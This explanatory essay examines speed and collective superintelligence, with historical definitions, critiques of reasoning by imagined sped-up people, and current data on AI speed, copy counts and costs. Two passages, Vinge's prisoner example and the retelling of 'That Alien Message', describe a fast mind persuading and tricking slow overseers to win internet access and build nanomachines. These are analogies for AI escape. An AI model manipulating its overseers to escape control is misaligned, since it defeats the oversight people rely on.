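# Speed and collective superintelligence: what follows from imagining faster or more numerous humans

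## What are speed, collective and quality superintelligence?

A superintelligence is a hypothetical mind that greatly outperforms the best human minds across many very general areas of thinking. A chess program does not qualify, however strong it is, because it only plays chess. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three forms. A speed superintelligence thinks faster than we do, a collective superintelligence consists of a great many minds working together, and a quality superintelligence thinks better than we do. The first two are much easier to imagine, because we can picture a capable person sped up or copied a million times.

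### The three definitions

Bostrom defines a speed superintelligence as one that matches everything a human mind can do and works far more quickly. He has a speedup of several orders of magnitude in mind, so a mind running at five times human speed would fall well short. His example is a whole brain emulation, a computer program that reproduces the workings of a human brain closely enough to think as its owner would. At ten thousand times human speed, the emulation could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon, because five hours would give it nearly six years of thinking time. At a million times human speed, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day.

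Wall-clock time is time as measured in the outside world. The speed factor, k, is how many times faster than a human a system thinks, so the system does k hours of human-equivalent thinking in one hour of wall-clock time.

Bostrom defined a collective superintelligence as a system "composed of a large number of smaller intellects" whose overall performance "across many very general domains vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system". This is a high bar because he counted firms, countries and even humankind as a whole as cognitive systems. He thought neither a 50% larger population nor a better conference format would meet it. He instead imagined MegaEarth, a planet with our communications technology and a million times our population. If a Newton or an Einstein arises at least once in every ten billion people, MegaEarth would have at least 700,000 of them alive at the same time.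 With AI, the members could all be copies of one program, and N is the number of copies running at once.

The definition does not require the collective to be wise. Bostrom described an organisation that could run most kinds of business and invent most kinds of technology, but neglected to protect itself against catastrophe and collapsed. He also allowed that collective superintelligence could gradually become quality superintelligence, since the members of a collective might end up as a single mind of higher quality if they were integrated tightly enough.

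Quality superintelligence is "at least as fast as a human mind and vastly qualitatively smarter". This form is the hardest to picture because nobody has met a mind above the human range, so Bostrom illustrated it by comparing humans with other animals. Elephant and whale brains probably have more raw computing power than ours. Ants live in large, well-ordered societies, and some chimpanzees have had years of intensive human teaching. Yet none of these animals has complex language or makes long-term plans as people do. Bostrom attributed much of this gap to particular features of how the human brain is built, since a lack of computing power or company doesn't explain it. A quality superintelligence would exceed us by at least as much as we exceed those animals.

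### Direct and indirect reach

Bostrom then asked which form can do the most, and his answer differs for direct and indirect reach. Direct reach is what a system can do with the abilities it already has. Indirect reach also includes what it could do by first creating another form of superintelligence and using it.

Bostrom gave no firm ranking of the three forms by direct reach, because so much depends on how fast the fast mind is or how large the collective is. Other things being equal, a speed superintelligence should do best at long chains of serial steps, where each step cannot start until an earlier one has finished. A collective superintelligence should do best at tasks that call for many different skills, or that people can divide into parts, work on at the same time and check separately. Bostrom ranked quality superintelligence highest "in some vague sense", since there may be problems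 that no number of ordinary minds can solve. He doubted that an office building full of hack writers could have produced the equal of *In Search of Lost Time*, which Marcel Proust wrote alone in a cork-lined bedroom.

*Superintelligence 5*, a guide written for an online reading group on the book, argues that a speed superintelligence should do at least as well as a comparable collective at any task, by taking the parts in turn. A collective needs a task that can be divided, loses time to communication between its members, and never contains a single unit as quick as a comparable fast mind. The obvious exception is a group whose members have different knowledge and approaches, but the guide treats even that as doubtful, because one fast system could try varied approaches at different times. The argument leaves open the empirical question of whether one system would vary its approaches as much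 as different people do.

According to Bostrom, all three forms have the same indirect reach, since any of them could in time develop the technology to create the others. A sped-up human who cannot solve a problem could design a better mind that can. Bostrom accepted that, by the same reasoning, present-day humanity has equal indirect reach too, provided that we ever build a superintelligence. Indirect reach covers whatever a system could eventually achieve, whether that takes a week or a thousand years. For practical purposes, what matters is his further claim that each of the three could create the others sooner than we could create any of them. That claim also presupposes that enough human-level thinking can work out how to build something better than itself.

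### Faster parts and faster thoughts

Bostrom expects machines to go far beyond us partly because electronic components are faster than biological ones and can form larger systems. A neuron peaks at about 200 cycles a second, while the microprocessors he had in mind run at about two billion, ten million times as fast. Nerve fibres carry signals at 120 metres a second or less, while light can carry them between processors at 300 million metres a second. Slow signals also limit a brain's size. For any two points in it to exchange a message and a reply within ten milliseconds, a brain must fit into roughly a tenth of a cubic metre, whereas an electronic system could be as big as a dwarf planet. The human skull holds somewhat fewer than 100 billion neurons, while supercomputers already fill warehouses.

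How fast a system thinks depends on how many serial steps a thought takes as well as how long each step lasts, so we cannot take the first of these ratios as the speed factor and conclude that a machine mind would run ten million times faster than a human one. Because neurons are slow, the brain relies on enormous numbers of them working at the same time, and anything it does in under a second cannot involve much more than a hundred serial steps.

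A crude calculation shows why faster components don't guarantee faster thought. Suppose that a thought takes a brain 100 steps, and that each of 100 billion neurons performs one operation per step. At 200 steps a second, the brain finishes in half a second. A single two-gigahertz processor that performs one operation per cycle needs about 83 minutes to do the same ten trillion operations. It takes ten thousand times as long as the brain even though it performs each operation ten million times faster than a neuron does. More processors would close the gap, and a program that reached the same thought with fewer operations would help too, so the speed of thought depends on parallelism and software as much as on clock speed. Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018) made the general point in *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* when they repeated Bostrom's figures. They wrote that clock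 speed alone does not determine even a processor's performance, and that the brain, which has no central clock, works far more in parallel than modern processors do.

Language models, the programs behind today's chatbots, do both parallel and serial work. They read and write text in tokens, each about three quarters of an English word. The chips do a huge amount of arithmetic in parallel for every token, but an ordinary language model writes its answer one token at a time, and each token depends on those before it. A long piece of written reasoning therefore takes many serial steps, and adding chips does not speed it up proportionally.

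In *Superintelligence*, a short essay published five years before the book, Bostrom (2009) named faster processing as the most obvious advantage of machines. He suggested that better architectures and learning algorithms, though harder to predict, might matter more. He also mentioned copying. A copied program starts with everything its predecessor had learned, whereas a new human starts out helpless.

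### How the idea developed

Earlier writers did not separate speed, numbers and quality so sharply. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an intelligence explosion. His definition covers what the machine can achieve but leaves open whether it does so through speed, numbers or quality.

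Twenty years later, in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff (1985) described a path to superintelligence that relied largely on increasing the number of machines. He began with a machine that had roughly human problem-solving ability in fields such as mathematics and science. He estimated that within little more than ten years, people could build ten thousand duplicates of it, with a combined capacity close to that of the world's computer science community. His final milestone was a machine with many times that capacity.

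Solomonoff wrote the growth down as two equations. Let c be the size of the community of computer scientists, human and artificial together, and x the computing power that a dollar buys, with both equal to 1 at the start. Let R be the rate of spending on artificial researchers. Then

dc/dt = Rx and d(ln x)/dt = Ac.

The first equation describes the purchase of researchers at the going price. In the second, the growth rate of computing power per dollar is proportional to the number of researchers, and Solomonoff chose A so that a community of constant size would double that power every four years. Together, the equations imply that c becomes infinite in a finite time. This takes about eleven years if a year's spending at the starting price buys machines equal to a tenth of the human community (R = 0.1), and less than five if it buys machines equal to the whole community (R = 1). Solomonoff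 thought the infinity meant that the equations fail near that point, but he still considered hundredfold growth within the eleven years very likely. The runaway growth comes almost entirely from the second equation, which assumes that twice as many researchers make hardware improve twice as fast, however many there are already.

In an afterthought, he doubted that simple counting was right, because it might underestimate machines. He wrote that two scientists who work more or less independently get about twice as much done as one, while two who communicate very well get far more done. He reasoned that a single large machine whose parts have full access to one another should therefore outperform a crowd of separate minds with the same total capacity.

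In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge distinguished between faster minds and qualitatively better ones. He called a human-equivalent mind running at higher speed "weak superhumanity" and reserved "strong superhumanity" for something more than that, doubting that any amount of extra speed would give a dog human insight. He thought weak superhumanity would still be powerful. He expected that a person locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly would eventually persuade them to open the door. Most speculation about superintelligence seemed to him to rest on the weak kind, but he thought the best guesses about the future would come from considering the strong kind.

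*The Singularity* (2010), by the philosopher David Chalmers, does not count speed alone as a gain in intelligence. It separates Good's intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", in which human-level machines design faster processors, run on them, and so finish the next design sooner. If every doubling in speed takes two years of the designers' own thinking time, the first takes two years of wall-clock time, the second one year, the third six months, and the infinite series is over in four years, though Chalmers noted that physical limits would stop it well before then. Either explosion could happen without the other. What Bostrom would later call a speed superintelligence is, in Chalmers's terms, a mind of human intelligence that works quickly. The disagreement is partly about a word, but it means that one author's claim about "superintelligence" may not apply to what another author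 means by the term.

### A definition built from experts and years

Recent industry work has tended to set the distinction aside. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, defines "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) as a system about as capable as a median human on most cognitive tasks, and "artificial superintelligence" (ASI) as one that exceeds large collectives of human experts on virtually all of them. The report compares ASI with collectives to avoid having to separate individuals from groups. Under its definition, one ASI may consist of millions of instances acting in parallel. Many of these might be agents, which are AI models that work through a task by themselves with tools such as a browser or a code editor.

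Genewein and colleagues require an ASI to at least reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem. The ASI must also be faster, say by a factor of ten or more. These hypothetical experts have only the technology and textbooks of 2010. Without that limit, a large enough group might first build an ASI and then give it the problem. In Bostrom's terms, the comparison includes the direct reach of human groups but excludes most of their indirect reach.

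A system could in principle come close to this bar without thinking any better than a person. If 30,000 experts work for ten years, they do 300,000 years of expert work. A system with N = 30,000 copies and a speed factor of k = 10 does the same amount in one year of wall-clock time. This would count as equal performance only if each copy were as good as an expert at every part of the problem, the copies coordinated as well as the people do, and no step depended on a process in the outside world that can't be sped up tenfold.

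## What does imagining faster or more numerous people show?

The calculation with 30,000 copies at ten times human speed follows a common pattern. We picture people whose abilities we know, multiply their speed or their number, and conclude that a machine could do whatever those people would do. For speed, the full argument has three premises:

1. At human speed, the system would achieve as much as a certain person in any length of time up to k years.
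2. The system does the same work k times as fast.
3. Everything the work needs from outside, such as replies, measurements and materials, also arrives k times as fast.

If all this is true, the system does in one year what the person would do in k years. The argument for numbers runs in parallel:

1. Each copy would achieve as much as a typical member of an organisation of N people.
2. N copies run at once, each with the tools and access that a member would have.
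3. The copies divide the work, share results and settle disagreements as well as the people would.

The copies then do what the organisation would do.

We can't infer from either conclusion what the people themselves would achieve. To estimate that, we can look at whole careers for a speed factor of 40 and at large firms for 100,000 copies, but writers often use much larger values. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, suggests that AIs could think 10,000 times faster than humans, even if each firing of a neuron takes a thousand transistor switches to match. Nobody has seen what one person could do in ten thousand years of work, so at that speed we are guessing about the person as well as the machine.

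### A lower bound and a magnitude

People draw two conclusions from imagining faster or more numerous humans. One is that the system can do at least what the person would do in k years, or what the organisation would do. The other is that the system is k or N times as capable as one person.

The lower bound needs only the premises listed above. It still holds if the system is better than a person at some of the work, because extra ability only adds to the total. If the outside world doesn't keep up or the copies coordinate badly, a weaker bound still holds. A sped-up person can do at least what they did before, since they can always wait for the world to catch up. A group can do at least what one member can, provided the others don't interfere.

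To say how much more capable faster or more numerous people would be, we also need output to grow in proportion to time or numbers, and we need a scale on which "ten times as capable" means something. If a thesis takes six years, a student sped up sixfold finishes it in one. An ordinary student has no thesis after a year, so the faster student's output isn't six times as large. In tic-tac-toe, a perfect player would play no better if sped up a million times.

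In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the AI researcher Marcus Hutter used tic-tac-toe to illustrate a ceiling on ability. He also showed that the apparent size of an improvement depends on the scale used to measure it. If a chess program is graded by a number I between 0 and 1, where 1 is perfect play, a rise from 0.9 to 0.99 is a 10% improvement. Converting the grades with the formula 1/(1 − I) keeps every program in the same rank, but the same rise becomes a tenfold improvement, from 10 to 100. Hutter found the original scale more plausible for chess, but there is no agreed scale for intelligence in general.

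Predictions of runaway growth, such as Solomonoff's, depend on the size of the effects involved. Yudkowsky, writing about Good's intelligence explosion, said the key issue was the returns on "cognitive reinvestment", which is how much mental work we get back when we put mental work into making minds larger, faster or better designed. We can't find out how large those returns are by imagining faster people.

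### More thought, but no more observations

Hutter's main point about speed is that speeding up both an agent and its surroundings changes nothing from the agent's point of view, while speeding up only the agent has the same effect as slowing down its world. *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) reproduces a passage in which Bostrom describes this slowing. To a mind running at ten thousand times human speed, a dropped teacup seems to take hours to reach the carpet.

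Suppose the world supplies r observations per year of wall-clock time. Over T years, a system with speed factor k does kT years of thinking but receives only rT observations, so it has k/r years of thought for each. A person who lived for kT years would receive krT observations. For example, if a telescope produces one image a night, an astronomer would collect about 365,000 images in a thousand years. A system with k = 1,000 would do a thousand years of thinking in one year, but would have only 365 images to think about.

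The fast system is therefore like an astronomer who has a thousand years to study one year's images, which is a weaker comparison than the usual one. Hutter expected such an agent to become more reflective and make better decisions, though he thought there might be a limit to what anyone can do with limited information. The shortage of information varies by task, since a fast system can read stored data, run simulations or write software without waiting for new observations. *Superintelligence 5* also mentions that a fast mind might cope with a slow world by being tiny or virtual. Later sections discuss how much waiting slows work that does depend on the world's pace.

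Speeding up an agent is equivalent to slowing down its world, so we can estimate the value of speed without building a faster model. *Gym-Anything-RT* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2026) tested AI models on 100 small visual games that keep moving while the model thinks, such as typing a code on a keyboard whose keys rotate. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed 9% of the games at normal speed, 17% when they ran four times slower, 48% at sixteen times slower, 57% at 64 times slower and 75% when they paused for each move. By Hutter's equivalence, a version of Astra running 64 times as fast should pass roughly 57%, a little over six times its normal score. Astra still failed a quarter of the games when it had unlimited time for each move.

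Extra reasoning helped mainly when the game paused for the model. At normal speed, Astra passed 8% of the games on its low-effort setting and 9% on its highest. With pauses, it passed 58% and 75%. These gains don't come from extra thought alone, because a slowed game also gives the model more screenshots per second of play. *Realtime-Bench* (2026), a similar test, shows the model one frame a second. If an enemy changes direction between frames, even a model that thinks instantly cannot respond until the next frame arrives.

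A fast but weaker system can also beat a slower, better one. *The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-6.1-sol, which took about 19 seconds per response, with Jev, a model that took about half a second. GPT-6.1-sol did better in five of six types of game when the games paused for each response. When the games kept running, GPT-6.1-sol averaged 1.51 points out of 100 and Jev averaged 13.51. Whether a system matches a person therefore depends on the pace of the task as well as on how well the system thinks.

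### "That Alien Message"

*That Alien Message*, a 2008 story by Yudkowsky, is about how much a civilisation could learn from very little data if it had enough time to think. On an Earth where the average IQ is 140, stars start to brighten and dim in a pattern that carries one bit a second. After a month and a half they have delivered 4,194,304 bits, which form a grid of 512 by 256 32-bit cells. The next grid comes ten years later. By then physicists have two leading theories, and the first 128 bits of the second grid are enough to rule one out. According to the other theory, the grids are pictures of objects in a five-dimensional space. Physicists have to make a major change to the equations of motion after the third grid, and the fifth looks almost exactly as they expected.

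The senders are aliens who think very slowly and appear to be running our universe as a simulation. The humans work out the aliens' psychology, talk them into granting internet access, and trick one of them into mixing proteins that assemble into tiny machines. This takes half a billion years for the humans and three days for the aliens. If the aliens' days are like ours, the humans are about 60 billion times faster.

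Yudkowsky concluded that even Einstein came nowhere near using his data efficiently. He wrote that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis. He accepted that one more bit cannot be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining probability. Singling out one theory among 2ⁿ equally likely ones therefore takes at least n bits on average. A theory that fits into a thousand characters of text needs about 8,000 bits, and the first grid alone holds more than 500 times as many.

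A computational physicist who writes as titotal replied that most of those bits repeat one another or have no bearing on the question. Once twenty frames have shown that an apple accelerates steadily, the twenty-first adds almost nothing. The video also doesn't favour Newton's law that masses attract each other. Two apples falling half a metre apart don't visibly approach each other, because the pull between them is a few trillionths of a newton, billions of times weaker than a gentle breeze. A camera on an accelerating spaceship would record the same fall. The classic evidence for general relativity over Newton includes a drift in Mercury's orbit of about a hundredth of a degree per century, which no webcam aimed at an apple could detect. The post opened by inviting readers to derive physics from pictures of an apple and some grass, which turned out to be computer graphics made by programs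 that contained no law of gravity.

Yudkowsky and titotal disagree less than they seem to. Yudkowsky claimed that a superintelligence would think of the theory, while titotal denied that it could establish that the theory was true. People with more time to think can produce more hypotheses and work out their consequences, but someone still has to make the observation that shows which one is right. In the story, too, the second and third grids settle questions that ten years of thought had left open.

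The humans in the story also have unusually good data. The message arrives without noise, its layout is regular enough to decode within hours, and the physics behind it is simple enough to show up in a few pictures. Its readers already have their own mathematics and the experience of living in a physical world. Later they read the aliens' physics papers, which report experiments that humans could not have run, and they use alien laboratories. They also have advantages besides speed. They are cleverer than we are, and when most of humanity goes into frozen storage, a hundred million people take turns serving in the nine-member crew that carries on the work. The story therefore supports a lower bound on what a fast, able and well-organised civilisation with good data could achieve, but it doesn't show how much of the success came from speed.

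Having plenty of data doesn't guarantee finding the right law either. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (Zhang Jiaxin, 2026), a Chinese newspaper article on whether AI can make discoveries like Einstein's, describes an experiment by the computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan and his colleagues. They gave an AI model data from many simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's law, and it came up with a different wrong law of gravity for each. Another model, trained only on text from before 1900, mostly failed to reconstruct modern physics, though it once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta. Both models were specially trained, so these results are weak evidence about the strongest general models. But they do show that the story relies on its readers' habit of looking for one simple law behind all the pictures.

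### One fast mind or many ordinary ones

Katja Grace's claim in *Superintelligence 5* that a fast mind can match any comparable group is persuasive for pure thinking. A mind running N times as fast as a person does N people's work in the same wall-clock time. It can also do things the group cannot. In Grace's example, a person at ten times normal speed finds a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching side by side finish only a little sooner than one.

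Organisations are slow for a related reason. Grace pointed out that a shop employee can stop a thief as quickly as anyone else, but the company has to do its own thinking beforehand, over months of setting up procedures and incentives. Bostrom had similarly noted in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* that nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

Even when the members of the group know different things, the arithmetic partly supports Grace. Suppose a thousand specialists have each trained for ten years. One mind would need ten thousand years of study to learn everything they know, which at k = 1,000 takes ten years of wall-clock time, as long as the specialists took. But the mind must be able to hold all that knowledge, and if it starts when the specialists have already qualified, it is ten years behind them. The section on groups of copies returns to the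 separate question of whether it would think in a thousand different ways.

Hutter's point about observations suggests another exception. A thousand people in a thousand places can watch a thousand things at once, which a fast mind in one place can't do, however quickly it thinks. To match them, it would need a thousand cameras or laboratories, which it could attend to in turn. Grace's claim holds if "comparable" includes having the same access to the world.

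Hutter noted that adding individuals makes none of them faster or cleverer. Ant colonies seem more intelligent than single ants, but he saw no obvious reason for a group's intelligence to keep increasing without limit as the group grows. He also saw no clear link between the number of people involved in a decision and how intelligent the result is.

### What comes along with the people

When we imagine a person sped up, we also imagine someone who keeps working, improves with practice and can take on related tasks, but none of these traits follows from speed or numbers.

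A person sped up a thousandfold for a year has to stay motivated for a thousand years. Readers who commented on Grace's guide wondered whether people would burn out ten times sooner, or would spend the extra time on video games and soap operas. Hutter remarked that immortality can cause laziness, and left open whether a theoretically optimal agent would become lazy. Current AI models have no body to tire, and an operator can start a fresh copy, but long runs can still go wrong. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026), from the British research funding agency ARIA, reports tests in which AI agents mixed 40 virtual compounds to find the best material. Agents that could write their own programs sometimes spent most of the run stuck in loops of debugging or optimising. Switching to a fresh copy ends the loop, but the new copy lacks what the old one had learned unless someone passes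 it on.

Much of what a person achieves in their tenth year depends on what they learned in the first nine. A faithful brain emulation would learn in the same way. A language model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training, usually stay fixed while it works, so new lessons have to go into notes or other text that it reads. This can work. In an experiment by Pan and colleagues, GPT-6.1-sol studied Jev's failures between games and wrote instructions for it, and two rounds raised Jev's average score from 13.51 to 24.19 without changing its weights. But instructions based only on recordings of the failures left the score at 13.08. The first round raised it to 19.35 when GPT-6.1-sol also tried out alternatives in paused or slowed games and Jev practised with draft instructions.

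Other results also suggest that models use lessons more easily than they acquire them. The pass rate of GPT-6 Luna, a weaker model than Astra, rose from 11.3% to 16.2% when Aggarwal and Welleck gave it a rulebook for games with unfamiliar controls. In the materials task, ARIA let agents pass advice on strategy from one run to the next and saw surprisingly little automatic benefit.

We also expect a person who is good at one kind of research to be at least passable at related kinds. ARIA tested this breadth by placing agents in five virtual worlds with invented natural laws, about five per world, and giving them up to 24 hours to discover the laws by experiment. Scores had risen a lot over six months of model releases, but they were uneven across worlds. In its best of three runs, GPT-5.5 found all five laws of the invented chemistry, while Gemini 3.5 Flash found two. In the world of cause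 and effect, Gemini found every law and GPT-5.5 missed one. Neither found more than three of the five laws in ecology, physics or genetics, and some of those laws were not found by any model.

A sped-up human may also be too modest a comparison for work that draws on many fields, because a language model starts with wider reading than any person has. To apply the comparison to a real project, we would have to check how well the system matches people on each kind of work that k years, or an organisation of N people, would involve. A high average score could hide failure on a task that the rest of the project depends on.

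## How fast are AI systems today, and how many copies can run?

Leading AI models write text dozens of times faster than people type, but they finish whole tasks only several times faster than skilled people. The number of copies that can run is harder to estimate because it depends on how much hardware an operator has and how fast each copy runs. On plausible assumptions, one large data centre can run about a million copies of a strong model at once.

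### Output speed

Most leading models produced between 50 and 100 tokens a second in late 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard*. An adult reads roughly 240 words a minute, speaks about 150 and types about 50. The table converts the models' speeds to words at three quarters of a word per token.

| Model | Tokens per second | Words per minute | Multiple of reading speed | Multiple of speaking speed | Multiple of typing speed |
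|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 30 | 1,350 | 6 | 9 | 27 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 67 | 3,000 | 13 | 20 | 60 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 89 | 4,000 | 17 | 27 | 80 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94 | 4,200 | 18 | 28 | 85 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 235 | 10,600 | 44 | 71 | 212 |
| Celeris-1 | 1,581 | 71,000 | 296 | 474 | 1,423 |

The fastest models are not the most capable. Artificial Analysis combines tests of knowledge, coding and science into one index, on which Opus 5.5 scores 59 and the much faster Haiku 5.5 scores 36. Models read text faster than they write it, because they can process a document's tokens in parallel. Genewein and colleagues note that today's models can read several books in seconds.

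Some providers sell extra speed. Anthropic offers a setting that makes the same Claude model write up to 2.5 times as fast. According to Anthropic's documentation page *Fast mode*, the setting doesn't change the model's abilities, and it speeds up writing more than it shortens the wait for the first token. Claude Opus 5 normally writes 52.8 tokens a second, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, so its fast mode should reach about 130.

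Fast mode for Opus 5 costs $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written, twice the standard prices that Artificial Analysis (2026) listed at the model's launch. When Anthropic introduced fast mode in February 2026, for Opus 4.6, it cost six times the normal price for the same 2.5-fold speedup (Willison, 2026).

### Time to finish a task

Output speed is a poor measure of thinking speed because models differ in how much they write to complete a task. GPT-6 Astra has five effort settings that control how much it reasons before it answers. In Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*, a later set of measurements, the model wrote 45 to 49 tokens a second at every setting. But it took 3.1 minutes per task at the lowest setting and 19.2 minutes at the highest, where it wrote more than five times as many tokens.

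The same problem affects comparisons between models. According to a newer version of Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard*, Haiku 5.5 writes 2.5 times as fast as Opus 5.5 but completes tasks only 1.7 times as fast, taking 14.7 minutes per task compared with 25.2 for Opus. This comparison doesn't account for Haiku's worse answers.

Counting tokens also misses any thinking a model does without writing it down. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* describes a test in which Astra had to answer without writing out its reasoning. It could solve about half of the problems that take a person a certain length of time, probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because Astra solved nearly everything in the test set. If a model takes three seconds to answer a problem that takes a person twenty minutes, it is 400 times as fast as the person, even if it writes only one word.

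A better measure is the wall-clock time an AI system needs for a task that takes a skilled person a known time. Dividing the human time by the system's time gives the speed factor, k, for that task. METR, an organisation that tests AI abilities, pays professionals to complete tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* states that agents are "typically several times faster than humans" on the tasks they complete. METR doesn't publish the agents' exact times, because they vary greatly with the provider and the agent's setup.

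Several times human speed is well below the 10 to 100 times that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has assumed for future systems. That figure may overstate how fast today's agents are, because it leaves out the tasks they fail. METR's professionals are also new to each task, and someone who already knew the project would finish sooner. METR attributes much of the agents' advantage to taking fewer actions, because they often write a program in one go and have less to look up. Part of their speed advantage therefore comes from wider knowledge rather than faster thinking.

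METR is better known for its "50% time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes humans, that an agent completes in half of its attempts. This measures how hard a task the agent can manage, not how fast it works, so an agent with a two-hour horizon might take ten minutes or an hour to do a task that takes a human two hours.

In office work, output speed and task speed can differ greatly. Artificial Analysis (2026) tested agents on tasks such as making financial models and board presentations, and estimated that Claude Fable 5 needed about 28.5 minutes per task. The model wrote 139,000 tokens at 91 a second, which takes about 25.5 minutes, and its tools ran for another three. A person would need 35 hours to type that many tokens, or about 104,000 words, but would write far fewer words to do the same task. If a professional needed four hours for the task, the speed factor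 would be about 8, and if they needed two eight-hour days, it would be about 34.

Newer models don't always finish sooner. On the same office tasks, Claude Opus 5 took over 36 minutes at its highest setting, about 50% longer than Opus 4.8, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*. Claude Fable 5.2, the top model on the newer leaderboard, averages 41.5 minutes per task on the general index. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, by contrast, reports that Astra needed about 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol needed about 75. OpenAI simulated these times instead of measuring them directly. Astra also scored higher, 72.6% against 65.7%.

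### Counting copies

To estimate how many copies can run at once, we divide the available computing power by the power that one copy needs:

N = uC / (2Pv)

Here C is the maximum number of operations per second the chips can perform, and u is the share of that maximum they achieve in practice. P is the number of weights the model uses for each token, and v is the number of tokens each copy writes per second. The 2 is there because each weight takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token.

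DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model with public weights, is a convenient example. *DeepSeek V4 Pro Gets Refreshed* reports that the model uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion weights for each token and writes 78.1 tokens a second. The size of the data centre and the value of u are assumptions.

1. Each token takes 2 × 49 billion = 98 billion operations. At 78.1 tokens a second, one copy needs about 7.7 trillion operations per second.
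2. Suppose that the data centre has 100,000 chips, each capable of a thousand trillion operations per second. Together they could perform 10²⁰.
3. Suppose that they achieve 10% of this, because chips that generate text spend much of their time fetching data from memory. That leaves 10¹⁹.
4. Dividing 10¹⁹ by 7.7 trillion gives about 1.3 million copies.

If the chips ran at 3% of their top speed, they could run about 390,000 copies, and at 30% they could run 3.9 million. Memory could lower the number further. Each copy has to store data about the text it is working on, so copies that handle long documents may fill the chips' memory before they use all the computing power. The formula also leaves out the computation needed to relate each new token to the earlier ones.

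With k = 5, those 1.3 million copies would do as much in an hour as 6.5 million people. They could also work all 168 hours of the week, so they would match about 27 million people with 40-hour jobs. These estimates hold only for work the model does as well as a person, and only if there are enough separate tasks for all the copies.

The number of possible copies is growing quickly. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing power, which counts better software as extra hardware, grows about tenfold a year. They round this down from 11.25, the product of yearly growth factors of 1.5 for computing power per dollar, 2.5 for spending on hardware and 3 for more efficient algorithms. If all three trends lasted another decade, effective computing power would grow by a factor of ten billion. We could then run about ten billion copies for every one we can run today, which is more than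 the number of people alive.

A data centre that keeps the same chips benefits only from better algorithms. If they make running a model three times as efficient, it can run 3.9 million copies after a year instead of 1.3 million. To reach 13 million, the owner would also have to buy more and better chips.

The tenfold figure also holds only if the copies stay equally capable. If next year's model needs ten times as much computing power per token, we will be able to run only as many copies of it as we can run of today's model now. Genewein and colleagues add that companies may use much of the new computing power for research or simulations. The researchers expect the computing cost of a fixed workload to fall at least fourfold a year, even if spending on hardware stops growing. At a fourfold drop each year, work that takes $1 billion of computing today would cost about $15,000 in eight years.

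### Trading copies for speed

In the formula, N and v are inversely related, so doubling the speed of every copy halves the number that the same hardware can run. The real trade-off is usually worse, because faster copies use the chips less efficiently. To write a token, the chips must fetch the model's weights from memory. Operators therefore group copies into batches, fetching the weights once to write the next token for every copy in the batch. Smaller batches make each step shorter, so each copy runs faster, but fewer copies share each fetch and the chips produce fewer tokens overall. Vercel, a cloud company, accordingly describes fast mode on its product page *Claude Opus 5 (Fast)* as a setting that allocates more computing power to each request.

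Prices give a rough idea of how many copies must be given up to run the rest faster. Opus 5's fast mode costs twice as much per token and writes 2.5 times as many tokens per second. If the doubled price reflects hardware use, each token takes twice as much chip time, so a fast copy occupies five times as much hardware as a standard one. Hardware for 1,000 standard copies would then run 200 fast ones, which together would write half as much. At the original sixfold price, the same hardware would run about 67 fast copies, with a sixth of the total output. Prices also depend on profit margins and demand, so the true numbers may be quite different.

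Because fast copies get less done in total, they are worth paying for mainly when the work is a long chain of serial steps.

### What an hour of agent work costs

Someone who rents AI models can run only as many copies as they can pay for. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated what agents cost for each hour the same work would take a person. He divided the cost of a task by the time a person would need to do it, using a METR chart that showed how several models' time horizons grew with spending per task.

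At the task length where each agent was cheapest, an hour of work cost from 40 cents for Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 to $40 for OpenAI's o3, compared with $120 for a human software engineer. A million dollars would buy about 8,300 hours of the engineer's work or 2.5 million hours at the lowest agent price. But agents cost much more per hour on tasks near the limit of their abilities. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, while o3 cost $350 an hour on 90-minute tasks. Ord suspected that METR's provisional price data made OpenAI's models look several times too expensive.

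Half of the attempts at these task lengths fail, so a success costs more than a single attempt. Customers would pay for two attempts per success on average if every attempt had an even chance, but the odds vary by task. In METR's tests on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third. Retrying, or running more copies, helps only with the remaining third.

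Ord found moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising as agents took on longer tasks. If so, the best agents may be too expensive for ordinary use when they first become able to do a job. Later prices vary widely, even between models of similar ability. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol both score 55 on Artificial Analysis's index at their highest settings, but Sonnet costs $10.02 per task and Sol costs $1.27. Fable 5.2 scores 65 and costs $26.54.

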